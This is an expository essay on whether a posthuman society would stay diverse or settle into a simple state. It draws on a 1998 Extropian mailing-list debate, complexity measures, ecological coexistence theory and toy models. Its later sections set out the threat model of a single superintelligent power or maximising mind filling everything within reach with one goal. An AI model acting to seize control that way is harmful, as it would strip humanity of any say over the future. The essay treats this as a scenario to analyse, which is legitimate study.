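# Would a Posthuman Society Become More Varied or Settle into a Simple State?

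## The question and the 1998 exchange that raised it

A posthuman society is a hypothetical society whose leading members are far more capable than anyone alive today. They could be humans who have enhanced themselves, machines, or human minds running as software. People who think about the long-run future disagree about how varied such a society would be. Some expect many ways of life to continue side by side, much as they do now, because no single one is best at everything. Others think that one way of life, one mind, or one endlessly repeated pattern could take over everything within reach, leaving the world permanently simpler than it is today. Members of an internet mailing list discussed an early version of this disagreement in a few messages in late 1998.

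The list's members took one of their central terms, "the Singularity", from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. Vinge (1993) argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that technology would soon create intelligence greater than the human kind, an event he called the Singularity. It could come about through superhumanly intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. Such minds could then design still better minds, faster and faster, a feedback that I. J. Good had described in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion". Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. Others have since used the word more loosely, but here it means the point at which minds much more capable than human ones begin to drive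 events.

In the *Transhumanist FAQ*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a posthuman as a being whose basic capacities exceed those of present humans so far that it is no longer unambiguously human. Bostrom (2003) added that the word does not imply that ordinary humans have gone. Arguments about variety often involve one kind of posthuman, the upload, which is a human mind run as software. A draft that Bostrom (1998) sent to the mailing list in August of that year describes uploading as scanning the structure of a brain's synapses and then carrying out the same computations on a computer. The resulting mind could keep backup copies, think as fast as its hardware allowed and need few resources. It could also reproduce by copying itself, so resources might quickly run short unless something limited the copying. A way of life now spreads by persuasion, conquest or the slow raising of children,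 but among uploads it could spread about as fast as someone could supply computers.

People disagreed about whether anyone could say anything useful about such a world. Vinge had written that at the Singularity "our models must be discarded". In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on the idea. He recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, thirteen did, Vinge replied, and the list then argued for two weeks. In the selected posts from that debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge reduced his claim to two points: superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued, and the progress it brought would be harder to understand than past advances. He said the form of the posthuman environment was "not at all specified or restricted".

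The programmer Hal Finney gave the best reason in those posts for thinking that a limited forecast is still possible. People often said that forecasting was hopeless because a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect. Finney answered that insects predict humans rather well, at the level of detail their behaviour requires. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it avoids large animals, and that rule works on people who want to catch it. Humans might similarly get a few coarse facts about posthumans right and miss nearly everything else. Whether a world contains many ways of life or one is roughly that kind of fact. Finney's argument shows only that the gap in intelligence does not make a correct coarse rule impossible, not that anyone has found one.

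### The posts of November 1998

The mailing list belonged to the Extropy Institute, which Max More and Tom Bell founded in 1990. The list followed in 1991, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. When a newcomer asked what Extropians believed, Yudkowsky (1998) described a philosophy centred on technological advance, especially the technological enhancement of the self. Most members believed that enormous change was coming, so they were free to argue about what would follow.

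The exchange began on 19 November, when Finney (1998) mentioned in passing that trivial strategies had tended to take over an artificial-life project. In this kind of computer simulation, programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Three days later Bostrom (1998), then at the London School of Economics, argued that the designers of such simulations find simple outcomes boring, so they change the settings until something interesting happens. He concluded that growing complexity may be much less natural than the surviving examples suggest, and that people may overestimate the chance that the far future will be complex.

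This is an argument about a biased sample. If it is sound, it removes one reason to expect complexity, but it provides no mechanism that would make a society simple.

About an hour later Bostrom sent a longer version, *Delicate complexity?* (Bostrom, 1998), which framed the disagreement. He sorted his fellow members into two groups. "Anders and Robin (and Max?)", meaning the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, Hanson and More, seemed to him to think that nature is full of checks and balances, and that tradeoffs and diminishing returns would guarantee that a large variety of strategies survived. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young writer on machine intelligence, and "other extreme singularians" seemed to think that the world might be more brittle and could easily end up in one of the "boring" states, by which he meant simple ones. Bostrom put himself partly in this second group.

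A strategy here is a lasting way of getting and using resources, whether a person, a machine or a whole culture follows it. The first group's argument, as Bostrom reported it, relies on tradeoffs and diminishing returns. A tradeoff means that being better at one thing means being worse at another. An animal with a thick shell is slow, and a firm that makes everything cheaply makes nothing to order. No strategy then wins everywhere, and the places where it does badly remain open to others. Diminishing returns means that each further unit of size or effort yields less than the one before. A strategy that already holds half the world gains little from holding a bit more, while a small rival gains a lot from the same addition, so the leader's advantage shrinks as the leader grows. Without these mechanisms, if size makes further growth easier, a small early lead keeps growing, and nothing restores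 the balance after a disturbance. Bostrom did not define "brittle", but the natural reading is that the variety lasts until a large enough disturbance ends it, and then does not return.

He guessed that this difference would turn out to be one of the basic dimensions in a factor analysis of how transhumanists think. Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a few underlying traits behind many separate answers. His post includes no survey to support the guess.

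Bostrom did the sorting himself and hedged it, putting a question mark after More's name and "to some extent" before his own. On 8 December Hanson (1998) replied that the sorting did not capture his opinion well and that he was unsure how much complexity the long term would hold. Yudkowsky (1998) had immediately restated the choice as between a maximally complex society and a maximally simple one. The two groups are therefore more useful as positions than as a record of who believed what. The positions are clear enough to argue about, but the word that divides them, "simple", is less clear.

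### Three things that "simple" can mean

In one of the first replies, two days after Bostrom's post, Bänder (1998) wrote that simple states "mostly turn out to be less than libertarian" and that any simple form of government is to some extent a dictatorship. Neither writer misused the word "simple", but Bänder applied it to who rules, which Bostrom had not mentioned, while Bostrom had applied it to strategies and to the state of a whole system.

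Bänder calls a world simple when it has few independent powers at the top, meaning agencies that none of the others can overrule. Bostrom calls the extreme case a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A world with several such powers is multipolar.

A world can also be simple in having few strategies, which is the sense closest to the wording of Bostrom's post. The opposite is variety, the number of different strategies that persist, weighted by how much of the world each one holds. If a hundred strategies survive but one holds 99 per cent of all resources, an unweighted count of a hundred is misleading. Ecologists usually correct for this by squaring each share, adding up the squares and dividing one by the total. Ten strategies with equal shares give exactly 10, while the lopsided world gives about 1.02, almost the same as a world with a single strategy.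 By this measure, a nature reserve for old-fashioned humans would add almost nothing to the variety of a universe that something else has filled.

"Simple" can also mean that the world has little structure, so a short description covers all of it. This sense concerns what the world is like in detail, regardless of who runs it or how many strategies its inhabitants follow.

The three can vary independently. A single world authority that kept the peace among ten thousand cultures and otherwise left them alone would be one power with many strategies beneath it. A million sovereign colonies, each founded by a copy of the same upload and sharing the same aims and methods, would have only one strategy, even though none could overrule another. A lone mind that spent a galaxy's resources on mathematics and music, never repeating itself, would be one power with one strategy but would produce an enormous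 amount of structure.

These cases matter because evidence for simplicity in one sense is easily mistaken for evidence of simplicity in another. A singleton might protect many ways of life, and rival powers might all come to resemble each other, so showing whether a singleton will form does not by itself show whether variety will last. The senses may have causal links between them, and some may be strong, but each link needs its own argument.

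### Measuring structure

Powers and strategies can be counted, at least in principle. Structure is harder to quantify, and people have proposed many measures of complexity. Lineweaver (2013), in *A simple treatment of complexity*, repeats the physicist Seth Lloyd's rough grouping of them into measures of how hard a thing is to describe, how hard it is to create, and how organised it is. Two measures based on description are enough to show why "maximally complex" is ambiguous.

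The Kolmogorov complexity of a thing is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. If a string of digits *x* represents the thing, or a full record of it, this length is written *K*(*x*). Anything with a pattern has low complexity, because a program can use the pattern instead of listing every digit.

The second measure is effective complexity, which the physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd define informally as the length of a highly compressed description of a thing's regularities. SFI Press dates their founding paper to 1996, two years before the exchange. They split a full description of a thing into a part that specifies what kind of thing it is and a part that specifies which one of that kind it is, and they measure only the first part.

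Let *E* be an ensemble, a list of possible strings with a probability for each, that serves as a theory of where *x* came from. *K*(*E*) is the length of the shortest program that specifies the ensemble. *H*(*E*) is its entropy, the average number of bits needed to pick out one member once the ensemble is known. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (2008) sets two requirements for a good theory. The string *x* must be a typical member of *E*, and the total *K*(*E*) + *H*(*E*) must not be much larger than *K*(*x*), so that the two-part description is nearly as short as the shortest possible one. The effective complexity of *x* is the smallest *K*(*E*) among the theories that meet both requirements.

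Suppose we have three strings, each a million digits long. The first repeats the digit 7. The second records rolls of a fair ten-sided die. The third describes a city, including its street plan, laws, trades and tram timetables, and where each resident was at noon.

The row of sevens scores close to zero on both measures. A one-line program can print it, and the string is entirely regular, so its pattern takes very little to describe.

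The random digits almost certainly have no pattern that would shorten a program, so the shortest program that prints them must essentially contain the digits themselves. At about 3.32 bits per decimal digit, that program is about 3.32 million bits long. No string of a million digits needs a much longer program, so on Kolmogorov's measure the random digits are about as complex as a million digits can be. Their effective complexity, however, is tiny. The theory "a million digits, all ten equally likely at every place" can be stated in one line. It meets both requirements, because the string is typical of it and its entropy of 3.32 million bits matches the length of the shortest program.

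The city scores lower than the random digits on the first measure and much higher on the second. Streets repeat, trams run every ten minutes, and bakers resemble other bakers, so a program can shorten the record. Suppose the shortest program is half the length of the record, or 1.66 million bits. The one-line theory that worked for the die now fails, because describing the city with it still takes 3.32 million bits in total, twice the length of the shortest program. Any theory that passes has to include the street plan, the laws and the timetables, which take many bits to describe. Where the residents stood at noon is mostly accidental, so the second measure leaves it out.

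So on Kolmogorov's measure, a "maximally complex" world is something like static, or a hot gas in which every particle moves independently and nothing lives. On the second measure, it is something like a city, but with richer structure. As Lineweaver puts it, if simplicity is the opposite of complexity, then complete order and random chaos are both simple. A society could therefore lose its structure by freezing into one repeated pattern, which was the subject of Bostrom's post, or by dissolving into noise.

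Effective complexity fits the ordinary use of the word better, but *Measuring complexity* (2019) reports that Gell-Mann and Lloyd themselves called it subjective, because the observer decides what to count as a regularity. They thought some such decision unavoidable. In a remark quoted in *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2010), they warn that with no further conditions "every entity would come out simple". Someone who counts a posthuman society's ways of life as the regularities, and everything else as accident, will find that its effective complexity depends mainly on how many strategies there are and how intricate each one is. Someone who cares about art or architecture will count different regularities and may rank two such societies in the opposite order.

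Both measures also miss a kind of richness that a short program can produce only after running for an enormous time. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) lists this as a defect of effective complexity, because some highly organised objects score low when their organisation comes mostly from a long computation rather than a long program. A civilisation that developed deterministically from a few pages of rules would count as simple because its description is short, however intricate it looked to its inhabitants.

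Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity or effective complexity for a real society, because the first is not computable in general and the second inherits the problem. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, whom Hanson had also invited to the September debate, complains in his notebook *Complexity Measures* that such quantities are almost never related to any other variable, and so belong to no theory of when or how things become complex. This is a serious problem for forecasting, because the measures can clarify what someone means by "complex" but can't help predict whether a society will be complex.

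### The pleasure machine

Bostrom's one example of a simple state, given in a parenthesis, was a universe transformed into a giant pleasure machine. He wrote that this might be simple, though not boring from the insiders' point of view.

The example doesn't settle how many powers such a universe would contain. One agency might build and run the machine. A thousand independent agencies might each conclude that pleasure is the thing to make and convert their own regions. Or the machine, once complete, might need no one to make decisions. The pleasure machine is most clearly simple in its number of strategies, because everything within reach serves one use.

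How complex the structure of a blissful posthuman society would be depends on how the society works inside. Suppose it consists of one module, a device that has a blissful experience, repeated across space. A full description needs only the module's design and the number of copies. Writing out an arbitrary fifty-digit number takes about 166 bits, so a universe full of modules is hardly more complex than a single one. But the design itself could be long if bliss requires something like a human brain, with its hundred billion or so neurons. And if every copy has different experiences, memories and jokes, the full description grows with the number of copies, and Kolmogorov complexity could become immense. Effective complexity would grow only to the extent that those differences followed patterns of their own rather than varying at random.

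Being simple is different from being boring, since simplicity depends on how long a description has to be and boredom depends on how somebody feels. By Kolmogorov's measure, a million random digits are as complex as a string of that length can be, but nobody would want to read them. The inhabitants of the pleasure machine would enjoy themselves by design, however monotonous it looked from outside. When Bostrom called simple states "boring", in quotation marks, he was borrowing the reaction of people who watch simulations on a screen.

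Bänder judged the example, as most readers probably would. He wrote that the pleasure machine would be something like *Brave New World*, heaven for some but not for him. Bostrom was asking what a posthuman society would tend to become, which is a separate question, since someone can dread the pleasure machine and still think it likely. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* (Bostrom, 1997), which he had last revised two months before the exchange, he had already proposed a kind of philosophy whose aim is prediction.

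Values still matter to a forecast because they can affect what happens. In the 2003 FAQ, Bostrom discussed what kind of society posthumans would live in, and part of his answer was "You decide", because choices made now and over the coming decades might influence the outcome. If enough powerful agents want variety and can enforce it, their preference is one of the causes to weigh, along with diminishing returns and the speed of copying. Nearly everyone today would be sorry to see variety go, but this is evidence about the future only to the extent that they, or successors who feel the same way, still have some say when the matter is settled.

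## The case for lasting variety

Bostrom described the defenders of variety as arguing that tradeoffs and diminishing returns guarantee it, but their own posts claim less. Neither Sandberg, in the messages just before Bostrom's, nor Hanson, in his reply to it, mentioned diminishing returns. They wrote about the consequences of failure, the effort of rebuilding, and the amount of difference that already exists. The argument from tradeoffs and diminishing returns is still useful, but ecologists have developed it far more carefully than anyone on the list did.

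### Spare copies and old code

Sandberg and Yudkowsky's disagreement about software started two days before Bostrom's post. Yudkowsky had guessed that posthuman minds, at least if they were maximising efficiency, would not duplicate calculations or build programs out of modules. He wondered whether the human race needed five billion copies of the algorithm for walking. He thought ideal efficiency would require a single posthuman entity in all the universes.

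Sandberg (1998) answered that efficiency has to include robustness. A mind that keeps only one copy of each skill can't use a skill if that copy is damaged or out of reach. He imagined a mind spread across the solar system that needs its skill at handling very cold things but has left that skill near the outer planets. A signal from Neptune takes about four hours to reach Earth, so fetching the skill would be slow. Leitl (1998), another member of the list, added that signalling might take so many resources that a distant copy would be useless.

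Yudkowsky (1998), in *SI: Singleton and programming*, replied that all five billion copies might fail in the same way. Even if a mind needed spares in case communications broke down, he saw no reason to keep billions when five would do. Sandberg (1998) answered that the copies were independent systems, and that he was claiming only that redundancy protects against local damage. Yudkowsky (1998) then asked whether posthumans were more likely to suffer from asteroid strikes or from Y2K, the flaw in the many programs that stored years as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. Keeping copies in different places protects against an asteroid strike, but not against a design flaw that every copy shares.

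Suppose each copy of a system has a one per cent chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that five copies all fail is one in ten billion, so a sixth would add little protection. But suppose there is also a one-in-a-thousand chance that a shared flaw disables every copy. No number of identical copies can bring the risk below one in a thousand, and only adding a system built differently will help.

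Yudkowsky's objection therefore counts against duplication but somewhat supports variety. He had himself suggested that there might be "multiple, separate algorithms" for the same job, and Sandberg asked whether that wasn't why people want individuals. Yudkowsky thought not. He asked Sandberg to imagine losing every algorithm he shared with other people and being put in charge of a "fleem grobbler", one of five independent systems for a nonsense task, and whether he would still be Anders Sandberg. This is a good point, because a single owner could keep five designs for everything important. Robustness is a reason to have a handful of different designs, but it doesn't settle whether anyone would live by them.

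They also disagreed about old code. Sandberg had warned that nobody can simply ignore legacy systems, the old software and equipment that newer things still depend on. If a program has no modules, any part may depend on any other, and the number of possible links grows much faster than the number of parts. A hundred parts can form 4,950 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500. Sandberg argued that every mind, including a posthuman one, can manage only so many dependencies. He thought designing everything from scratch whenever the need arose sounded "very uneconomical".

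Yudkowsky agreed that humans and evolution are stuck with their legacy systems. But he expected posthumans to have far more computing power than it had taken to create their old applications, and to use the excess to redesign them. Sandberg asked where the excess would come from. He argued that unless the inhabitants were extremely uniform, they would want computing power for many things, such as storing descendants, useful programs and pictures, and redesigning old code would have to compete with these uses. Yudkowsky answered that he assumed computing power would keep growing, and that old code would never become a bottleneck because anything central would be worth redesigning.

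Both could be right about different code. Rewriting a program is worthwhile when it uses fewer resources than it saves over all later runs. If a rewrite uses a thousand units and saves one unit per run, a program that runs a million times a day makes up for the rewrite in about a minute and a half, while one that runs once a year takes a thousand years. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same point when he asked why anyone would spend a million generations evolving code that needs to run only once. On this reasoning, frequently run code gets replaced and the rest survives. That preserves differences, but mostly in parts of the world that hold few of its resources, so they add little to a weighted measure of variety.

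The busy parts might still differ from each other if different problems need different methods. Sandberg said he would be very surprised if one general method could turn any specification into an optimal design. Yudkowsky considered the two familiar styles of programming, out of a vast space of styles, to be products of limited intelligence, and said the ideal solution would have no pattern. Sandberg asked what it would be ideal for, and suggested that it might suit compressing data but not maintaining or extending the system, since engineers need to be able to find the part of a program they want to change.

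Even so, a world that needs many methods doesn't need many strategies if one mind can store all the methods and switch between them. Leitl's argument for keeping some old code, but not all of it, suggests why such a mind might be at a disadvantage. A mind can't use the same resources both to store old skills and to compute, so one that stores too many loses to rivals that divide their resources differently. He thought it just as absurd for a mind to throw everything away and constantly reinvent itself. If storage takes resources away from computing, a specialist that keeps only the skills it uses can beat a generalist at those skills. Whether its advantage is large enough to matter depends on how much of a mind's resources storage will take, and nobody in the exchange offered an estimate.

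Sandberg (1999) also thought that the starting point favoured many minds over one. He found it ironic that people so often suggested "borganisms", group minds made by merging individuals, because they looked harder to build than individuals. Human minds evolved to be separate, and it is probably easier to extend each of them than to connect them usefully. This argument is reasonable for enhanced humans and uploads, but much weaker for a machine mind designed from the start to work as one.

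The deepest disagreement was over whether there would be many parties at all. Sandberg's argument from rival uses depends on inhabitants wanting different things. Yudkowsky did not believe in a Singularity made up of many individuals, because he expected goals to converge at high enough intelligence. If he was right, nobody would compete for the computing power. Sandberg expected survival after the Singularity to become a matter of software and patterns, with strategies at least as diverse as today's memes, the ideas and habits that people copy from each other. However, he gave no separate reason why the variety of goals would last.

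### Legacy capital and predators

Hanson replied to Bostrom that the world is "pretty damn complex now" and that he foresaw no sudden transition big enough to eliminate that complexity. He also saw a lot of "legacy capital" that encourages entities to stay compatible with their diverse older versions.

Capital here means anything people have built up that remains useful, such as machines, software, contracts and skills. Much of it is useful only to someone compatible with it. An upload that redesigns the format of its memories may no longer be able to read its old records, exchange skills with earlier copies of itself, or use tools that others wrote for the old format. It will make the change only if the gain exceeds these losses, and often it will keep the old format or carry a translator. Another upload with a different history faces the same choice with a different format. Each has a reason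 to stay close to its own past, so the two remain different.

This argument is good for the near term but weaker over a long period, because legacy capital slows the loss of variety without replacing what is lost. Legacy capital also becomes a smaller share of the total as an economy grows. If total capital doubled every year and the old stock stayed the same size, the old stock would be less than a thousandth of the total after ten years. Hanson could answer that people build each new layer to fit the one before, so differences pass down even when little of the original capital remains. Languages and legal systems have developed in roughly this way. But compatibility can also destroy variety when everyone wants to be compatible with the same large system, which gives that system increasing returns to size.

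How suddenly the change happens also matters. If the fastest-moving group needs the rest of the economy at every step, it has to stay compatible with it, but a group that could quickly rebuild everything it needed by itself could abandon the old capital. Yudkowsky granted that there is "a lot of inertia that derives from human nature", but he expected things to move faster once human nature was no longer the limit. The "extreme singularians" therefore denied Hanson's premise that no such sudden transition is coming. Hanson's post states this premise as something he expects, without arguing for it, and he did not claim that it guaranteed any outcome.

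Bänder wrote that evolution provides checks and balances: if any part of the system becomes too strong, sooner or later something will evolve to prey on it, and if nothing does, the part will keep growing until it collapses under its own weight.

Predators can help preserve variety. Something common offers more to anyone who learns to exploit it, as a widely used operating system does to people who write viruses. If predators concentrate on whatever is common, they hold it back, which gives rarer things some relief. But such a predator can emerge only if somebody outside the dominant part of society has the resources and freedom to experiment. A dominant power that controls all copying of minds and programs might prevent that. A predator that attacks common and rare things alike doesn't protect variety, and may wipe out the rare ones first.

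The other half is harder to use. Bänder gave no time limit for a dominant strategy to collapse, so its continued success could never count against his claim. A collapse also does not bring back what the strategy had already destroyed, so an empire's fall leaves room for its neighbours only if some have survived.

### When competitors can live together

Ecologists have long had a reason to doubt that variety persists on its own. In the 1930s the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause tested mathematical models of competition on protozoa. The hypothesis named after him, as Simha and colleagues (2022) summarise it, is that if two species need the same ecological resources, the one better able to exploit them will outcompete the other. Ecologists who find two species living together therefore have to look for some difference in how they live.

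The hypothesis owes its usual name to the biologist Garrett Hardin, who summarized it in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle* (1960) as "Complete competitors cannot coexist". He meant that if two populations that don't interbreed do the same thing in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster, the faster one eventually displaces the other completely. Hardin added that no two things in the real world are exactly equal, so one of the two will always be faster.

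His illustration was a savings bank with two depositors, one earning 2 per cent compound interest and the other 2.01 per cent. Whenever their accounts total two million dollars, the bank removes one million, taking from each in proportion to his balance. This cap represents the limited food and space in any environment. Eventually the second depositor has all the money. Starting from equal accounts, he needs about 47,000 years to reach a 99 per cent share, a short time in geological terms. If the same interest were paid every hour instead of every year, he would need a little over five years. Small advantages that have not had time to matter among humans could therefore matter among minds that copy themselves quickly.

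Hardin acknowledged that the competitive exclusion principle is hard to test. If one species dies out, the ecologist counts the principle as confirmed. If both survive, the ecologist concludes that they must differ in some unnoticed way and looks again. Hardin accepted that this is circular when someone tests the principle alone, but he said the same of Newton's first law, since no object is free of all forces. He argued that scientists test a whole model and revise whichever part seems best to revise. So the principle can't by itself predict that a particular set of competitors will shrink to one. A forecaster must also know that the competitors are doing the same thing, and nobody knows whether that would be true of posthuman strategies.

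The best-known warning against careless use of the principle is Hutchinson's *The Paradox of the Plankton* (1961). It considers phytoplankton, tiny drifting organisms that mostly live by photosynthesis in lakes and seas. They share water with little structure and compete for the same sorts of materials, including carbon dioxide, nitrogen and phosphorus. Many species live together, even though these nutrients can be very scarce in summer and the severe competition that follows should leave only one. Hakai Magazine's *Why Are There So Many Kinds of Phytoplankton?* puts the number of species in the upper ocean in the thousands.

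Hutchinson reasoned that the competitive exclusion principle follows mathematically from a few postulates, so if plankton violate it, at least one postulate must be false for plankton. The obvious candidate was the assumption of equilibrium. The faster competitor wins in the long run under constant conditions, but conditions in a lake change with the weather, perhaps before any species has had time to eliminate the others. Later research confirmed that outside disturbances can let many species persist. It also showed that competition among several species can itself produce oscillations and chaos, so that species rise and fall even when outside conditions are constant.

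The plankton are good evidence that a seemingly uniform world can support many strategies, even when its inhabitants all seem to need the same resources. An observer in 1961 who had only the theory would have predicted one species and been badly wrong. Someone who predicts that posthumans competing for energy and matter must all end up alike could be making the same mistake. But some of the proposed explanations for the plankton's variety depend on disturbances that the plankton can't control. A posthuman society might be able to eliminate such disturbances, and might well want to.

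Ecologists now test for coexistence by checking what happens to each species when it is rare. Chesson (2000), in *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, measures stable coexistence by the long-term rate at which each member of a community recovers from low density. For two species, the test is whether a few individuals of either one would increase in number where the other is common and settled. If both would, neither can drive the other out. *The Invasion Criterion* (2019) describes this approach as a common thread in new theory across several fields of ecology, though researchers still don't use the available tests enough.

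Chesson divides the causes of coexistence into two kinds. Equalizing mechanisms reduce the average advantage of one species over another. Stabilizing mechanisms make each species limit itself more than it limits its competitors, for example because each uses a different resource or because predators concentrate on whichever species is common. Equalizing mechanisms alone are not enough for lasting coexistence, because the weaker of two almost equal competitors declines slowly, as in Hardin's bank, but nothing helps it recover.

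A changing environment can also be stabilizing. For small fluctuations, Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, give the average growth rate of a species as approximately

average *E* + average *C* + *γ* × cov(*E*, *C*)

Here *E* is the effect of the environment on the species, *C* is the effect of its interactions with others and with its own kind, and cov(*E*, *C*) measures how far the two rise and fall together. *γ* measures how much the benefit of a good environment depends on the state of those interactions. When a common species has a good year, its numbers rise and its members crowd each other. A rare species can have a good year without that crowding, and if it loses little in bad years, it becomes more common over time. Ecologists call this the storage effect. Software might be unusually well suited to it, since an unpopular way of life could be archived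 using almost no resources until conditions favoured it again. But someone would have to maintain the archive and be willing to run what was in it.

Barabás and colleagues assume that the fluctuations are small and that their statistics stay the same over time, and they warn that the theory usually can't be applied to communities with many species. A society that keeps inventing things has many strategies, and its statistics change. The test still makes clear what lasting variety would require of such a society, but nobody could carry it out in advance.

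Sandberg preferred continual change to a settled balance. A member of the list had asked in 2001 what stable outcome there could be except total death or a "Sysop", a machine that would watch over everyone. "Stable states are dead states", Sandberg (2001) replied. He suggested an ever-growing "selforganised critical state", in which disasters happen and countermeasures emerge. The usual example from physics is a pile of sand that grows grain by grain and stays close to the slope at which it slides, so it has avalanches of many sizes but remains a pile. Sandberg admitted that his sketch was messy and hard to analyse. It also requires a supply of new strategies, as the pile requires new sand. They must arise at least as fast as disasters and competition remove existing strategies, and no disaster can be so large that it stops new strategies from arising.

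### Diminishing returns are not enough

We can check the claim in Bostrom's summary by applying the test for rare competitors to a small example. Suppose two strategies, A and B, hold shares *a* and *b* of the world, where *a* + *b* = 1. For each unit of resources it holds, A earns 10 − 8*a* and B earns 6 − 4*b*. Both have diminishing returns, since each earns less per unit as its share grows. Whichever earns more per unit gains share from the other.

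When B is very rare, A holds nearly everything and earns about 2, while B earns about 6, so B grows. When A is very rare, A earns about 10 and B about 2, so A grows. The two therefore coexist. They balance when A has two thirds of the world and B has one third, because 10 − 8*a* and 6 − 4*b* then both equal about 4.67. If a disturbance pushes A up to 90 per cent, A earns 2.8 and B earns 5.6, so the shares move back towards that balance.

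If B's base is lowered from 6 to 1, B earns 1 − 4*b*. When B is rare it earns about 1, while A, with nearly the whole world, earns about 2, so B keeps shrinking until A has everything. Both strategies still have diminishing returns, as steep as before, but A's returns never fall below B's.

In general, let A earn *P* − *pa* and B earn *Q* − *qb*, with *p* and *q* positive. B can recover from rarity if *Q* is greater than *P* − *p*, and A can recover if *P* is greater than *Q* − *q*. Both conditions hold, and the two coexist, when A's head start, *P* − *Q*, is between −*q* and *p*. In the first case the head start is 4 and *p* is 8, so B survives. In the second case the head start is 9 and B does not survive. Diminishing returns therefore secure coexistence only if they are steep enough relative to the gap between the competitors.

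The gap could also widen because the leader improves. If B stays at its original base of 6 and A raises its own from 10 to 15, the head start is again 9 and B dies out, even though the returns to size haven't changed. A defender of variety therefore has to worry about one group of minds learning to improve itself much faster than the others.

Ways of life can also coexist with very little variety. With a base of 2.12, B still recovers when it becomes rare, but it settles at 1 per cent of the world, which adds little to variety when each way of life is weighted by its share. Tradeoffs and diminishing returns might protect a thousand minor ways of life without preventing one from holding nearly everything.

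### What Sandberg hoped for

In a February 1997 discussion of ecological catastrophe, Sandberg (1997) wrote that he regarded complex, diverse systems as "a fundamental good", on a basis he called completely arbitrary. Finney asked whether this meant demolishing the rainforests if technology could replace them with far more diverse designed ecosystems. Sandberg thought that a world with both rainforests and "digital diamond coral reefs" would be richer than a world with only the reefs. He said it was quite possible that such a world would come about, because powerful computing systems had room for tremendous diversity. But room for diversity does not guarantee it, since the same systems could be filled with copies of a single kind of inhabitant.

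Bostrom (1997), in *Anders Sandberg's Value System*, asked what it meant to say that this ethic "works quite well", and passed on a theory from the philosopher David Pearce. Pearce supposed that Sandberg's dopamine system was so active that boredom was the closest he came to suffering, and that he therefore took boredom for evil and complexity for the supreme good. Sandberg answered "Touché!" and agreed that he considered boredom one of the greatest evils in the universe, which he said was one of the reasons he had become a transhumanist. He also defended the ethic seriously, saying that he could use it to derive ordinary rules, such as the one against killing, without extra assumptions.

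A wish for variety might make someone too ready to accept arguments for it, but it doesn't make the arguments bad. Shared flaws and the effort of rewriting old code would matter just as much if Sandberg had preferred a uniform world. His preference is a reason to check whether each argument holds up without it. The argument about rival uses for computing power is the most likely to fail this check, because it assumes that people will go on wanting different things.

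More than twenty years later, Sandberg still had the same hope. In *The Mega-Diverse Coral Reef Future of Humanity* (Laurenson, 2020), an interview with the journalist Lydia Laurenson, he said that he wanted "a future like a coral reef", with many posthuman offshoots competing and living in odd partnerships. A reef has moray eels, and he thought that suffering would remain in this future too. He also dreaded "attractor states", conditions that draw a society in and hold it there, which could leave everything "eternally homogenous, painful, or bad". His dread suggests that he did not think tradeoffs and diminishing returns guaranteed variety.

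## The case for a simple end state

There are two arguments for expecting the kind of state that Sandberg dreaded. In the first, a single power with no rivals uses everything within reach for one purpose. In the second, nobody is in charge, and competition eliminates every way of life that spends resources on anything except getting more of them. Since the first danger comes from a lack of competition and the second from a great deal of it, protecting the world against one may expose it to the other.

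### Every Singularity alike from outside

Sandberg had told Yudkowsky that reality favours whatever is good at surviving, because survivors pass on their information. On 21 November 1998 Yudkowsky replied that he was not sure evolution and singletons were compatible. Natural selection works only if differences between variants lead some to leave more descendants than others. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence might determine everything, so that every Singularity would behave identically when seen from outside. They might all expand in every direction at the speed of light, for example, or all dive into a black hole. Two civilisations that both expand at the speed of light gain territory equally fast, whatever goes on inside them, so selection favours neither.

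He applied similar reasoning to evolution inside such a civilisation. New strategies would have to spread against the superintelligence's wishes, or differ only in ways that it didn't care about. He doubted that either would happen. He saw no reason to think that evolution, powerful as it seems to humans, could prevail against minds so much more capable than theirs.

If, as this argument holds, selection can't favour one civilisation over another, it can't produce new variety, but it can't eliminate unusual civilisations either. Yudkowsky was willing to suppose that civilisations differed internally, so a thousand of them could look identical from a distance and still contain a thousand different ways of life. To conclude that they would also be simple inside, he needed a claim about what the minds in charge would want. In 1998 he relied on his belief that the goals of very intelligent minds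 converge. He later gave a different argument, which works even if such minds never agree.

### How one goal could fill everything

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. His main example is boredom. A mind with nearly all human values except the wish to avoid repetition might find the best experience it could and replay it until the end of time.

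An intelligent mind need not dislike repetition. Yudkowsky thought that human boredom, which makes people seek a steady trickle of novelty for its own sake, is just one algorithm that evolution happened to produce. Most possible minds that maximise something would explore only while it helped them find a better option, and would then repeat the best one they had found.

An example shows why this leads to uniformity. Suppose a mind controls a billion stars and can use each to run one of two experiences, A or B. By its own standards, a star running A is worth 100 and a star running B is worth 99.9. If the mind adds up the value of all its stars, it does best by running A on every one, even though B is worth almost as much.

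Now suppose that each repetition of an experience adds less value for the mind, so that *n* stars running A are worth 100 × √*n* in total, and *m* stars running B are worth 99.9 × √*m*. Total value is highest when each experience gets stars in proportion to the square of its base value, so here A and B each get almost half the stars. Even if B's base value were only 50, it would get a fifth of them.

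A mind without competitors has nothing outside itself to limit it, so it will spread its resources over many uses only if it values variety or its goal happens to require it. Any diminishing returns would come from its own preferences. Exploration wouldn't change this much. The mind could devote a million stars to testing alternatives and still use 99.9 per cent of its territory for the best strategy, in which case the effective number of strategies, weighted by their shares, would be about 1.002.

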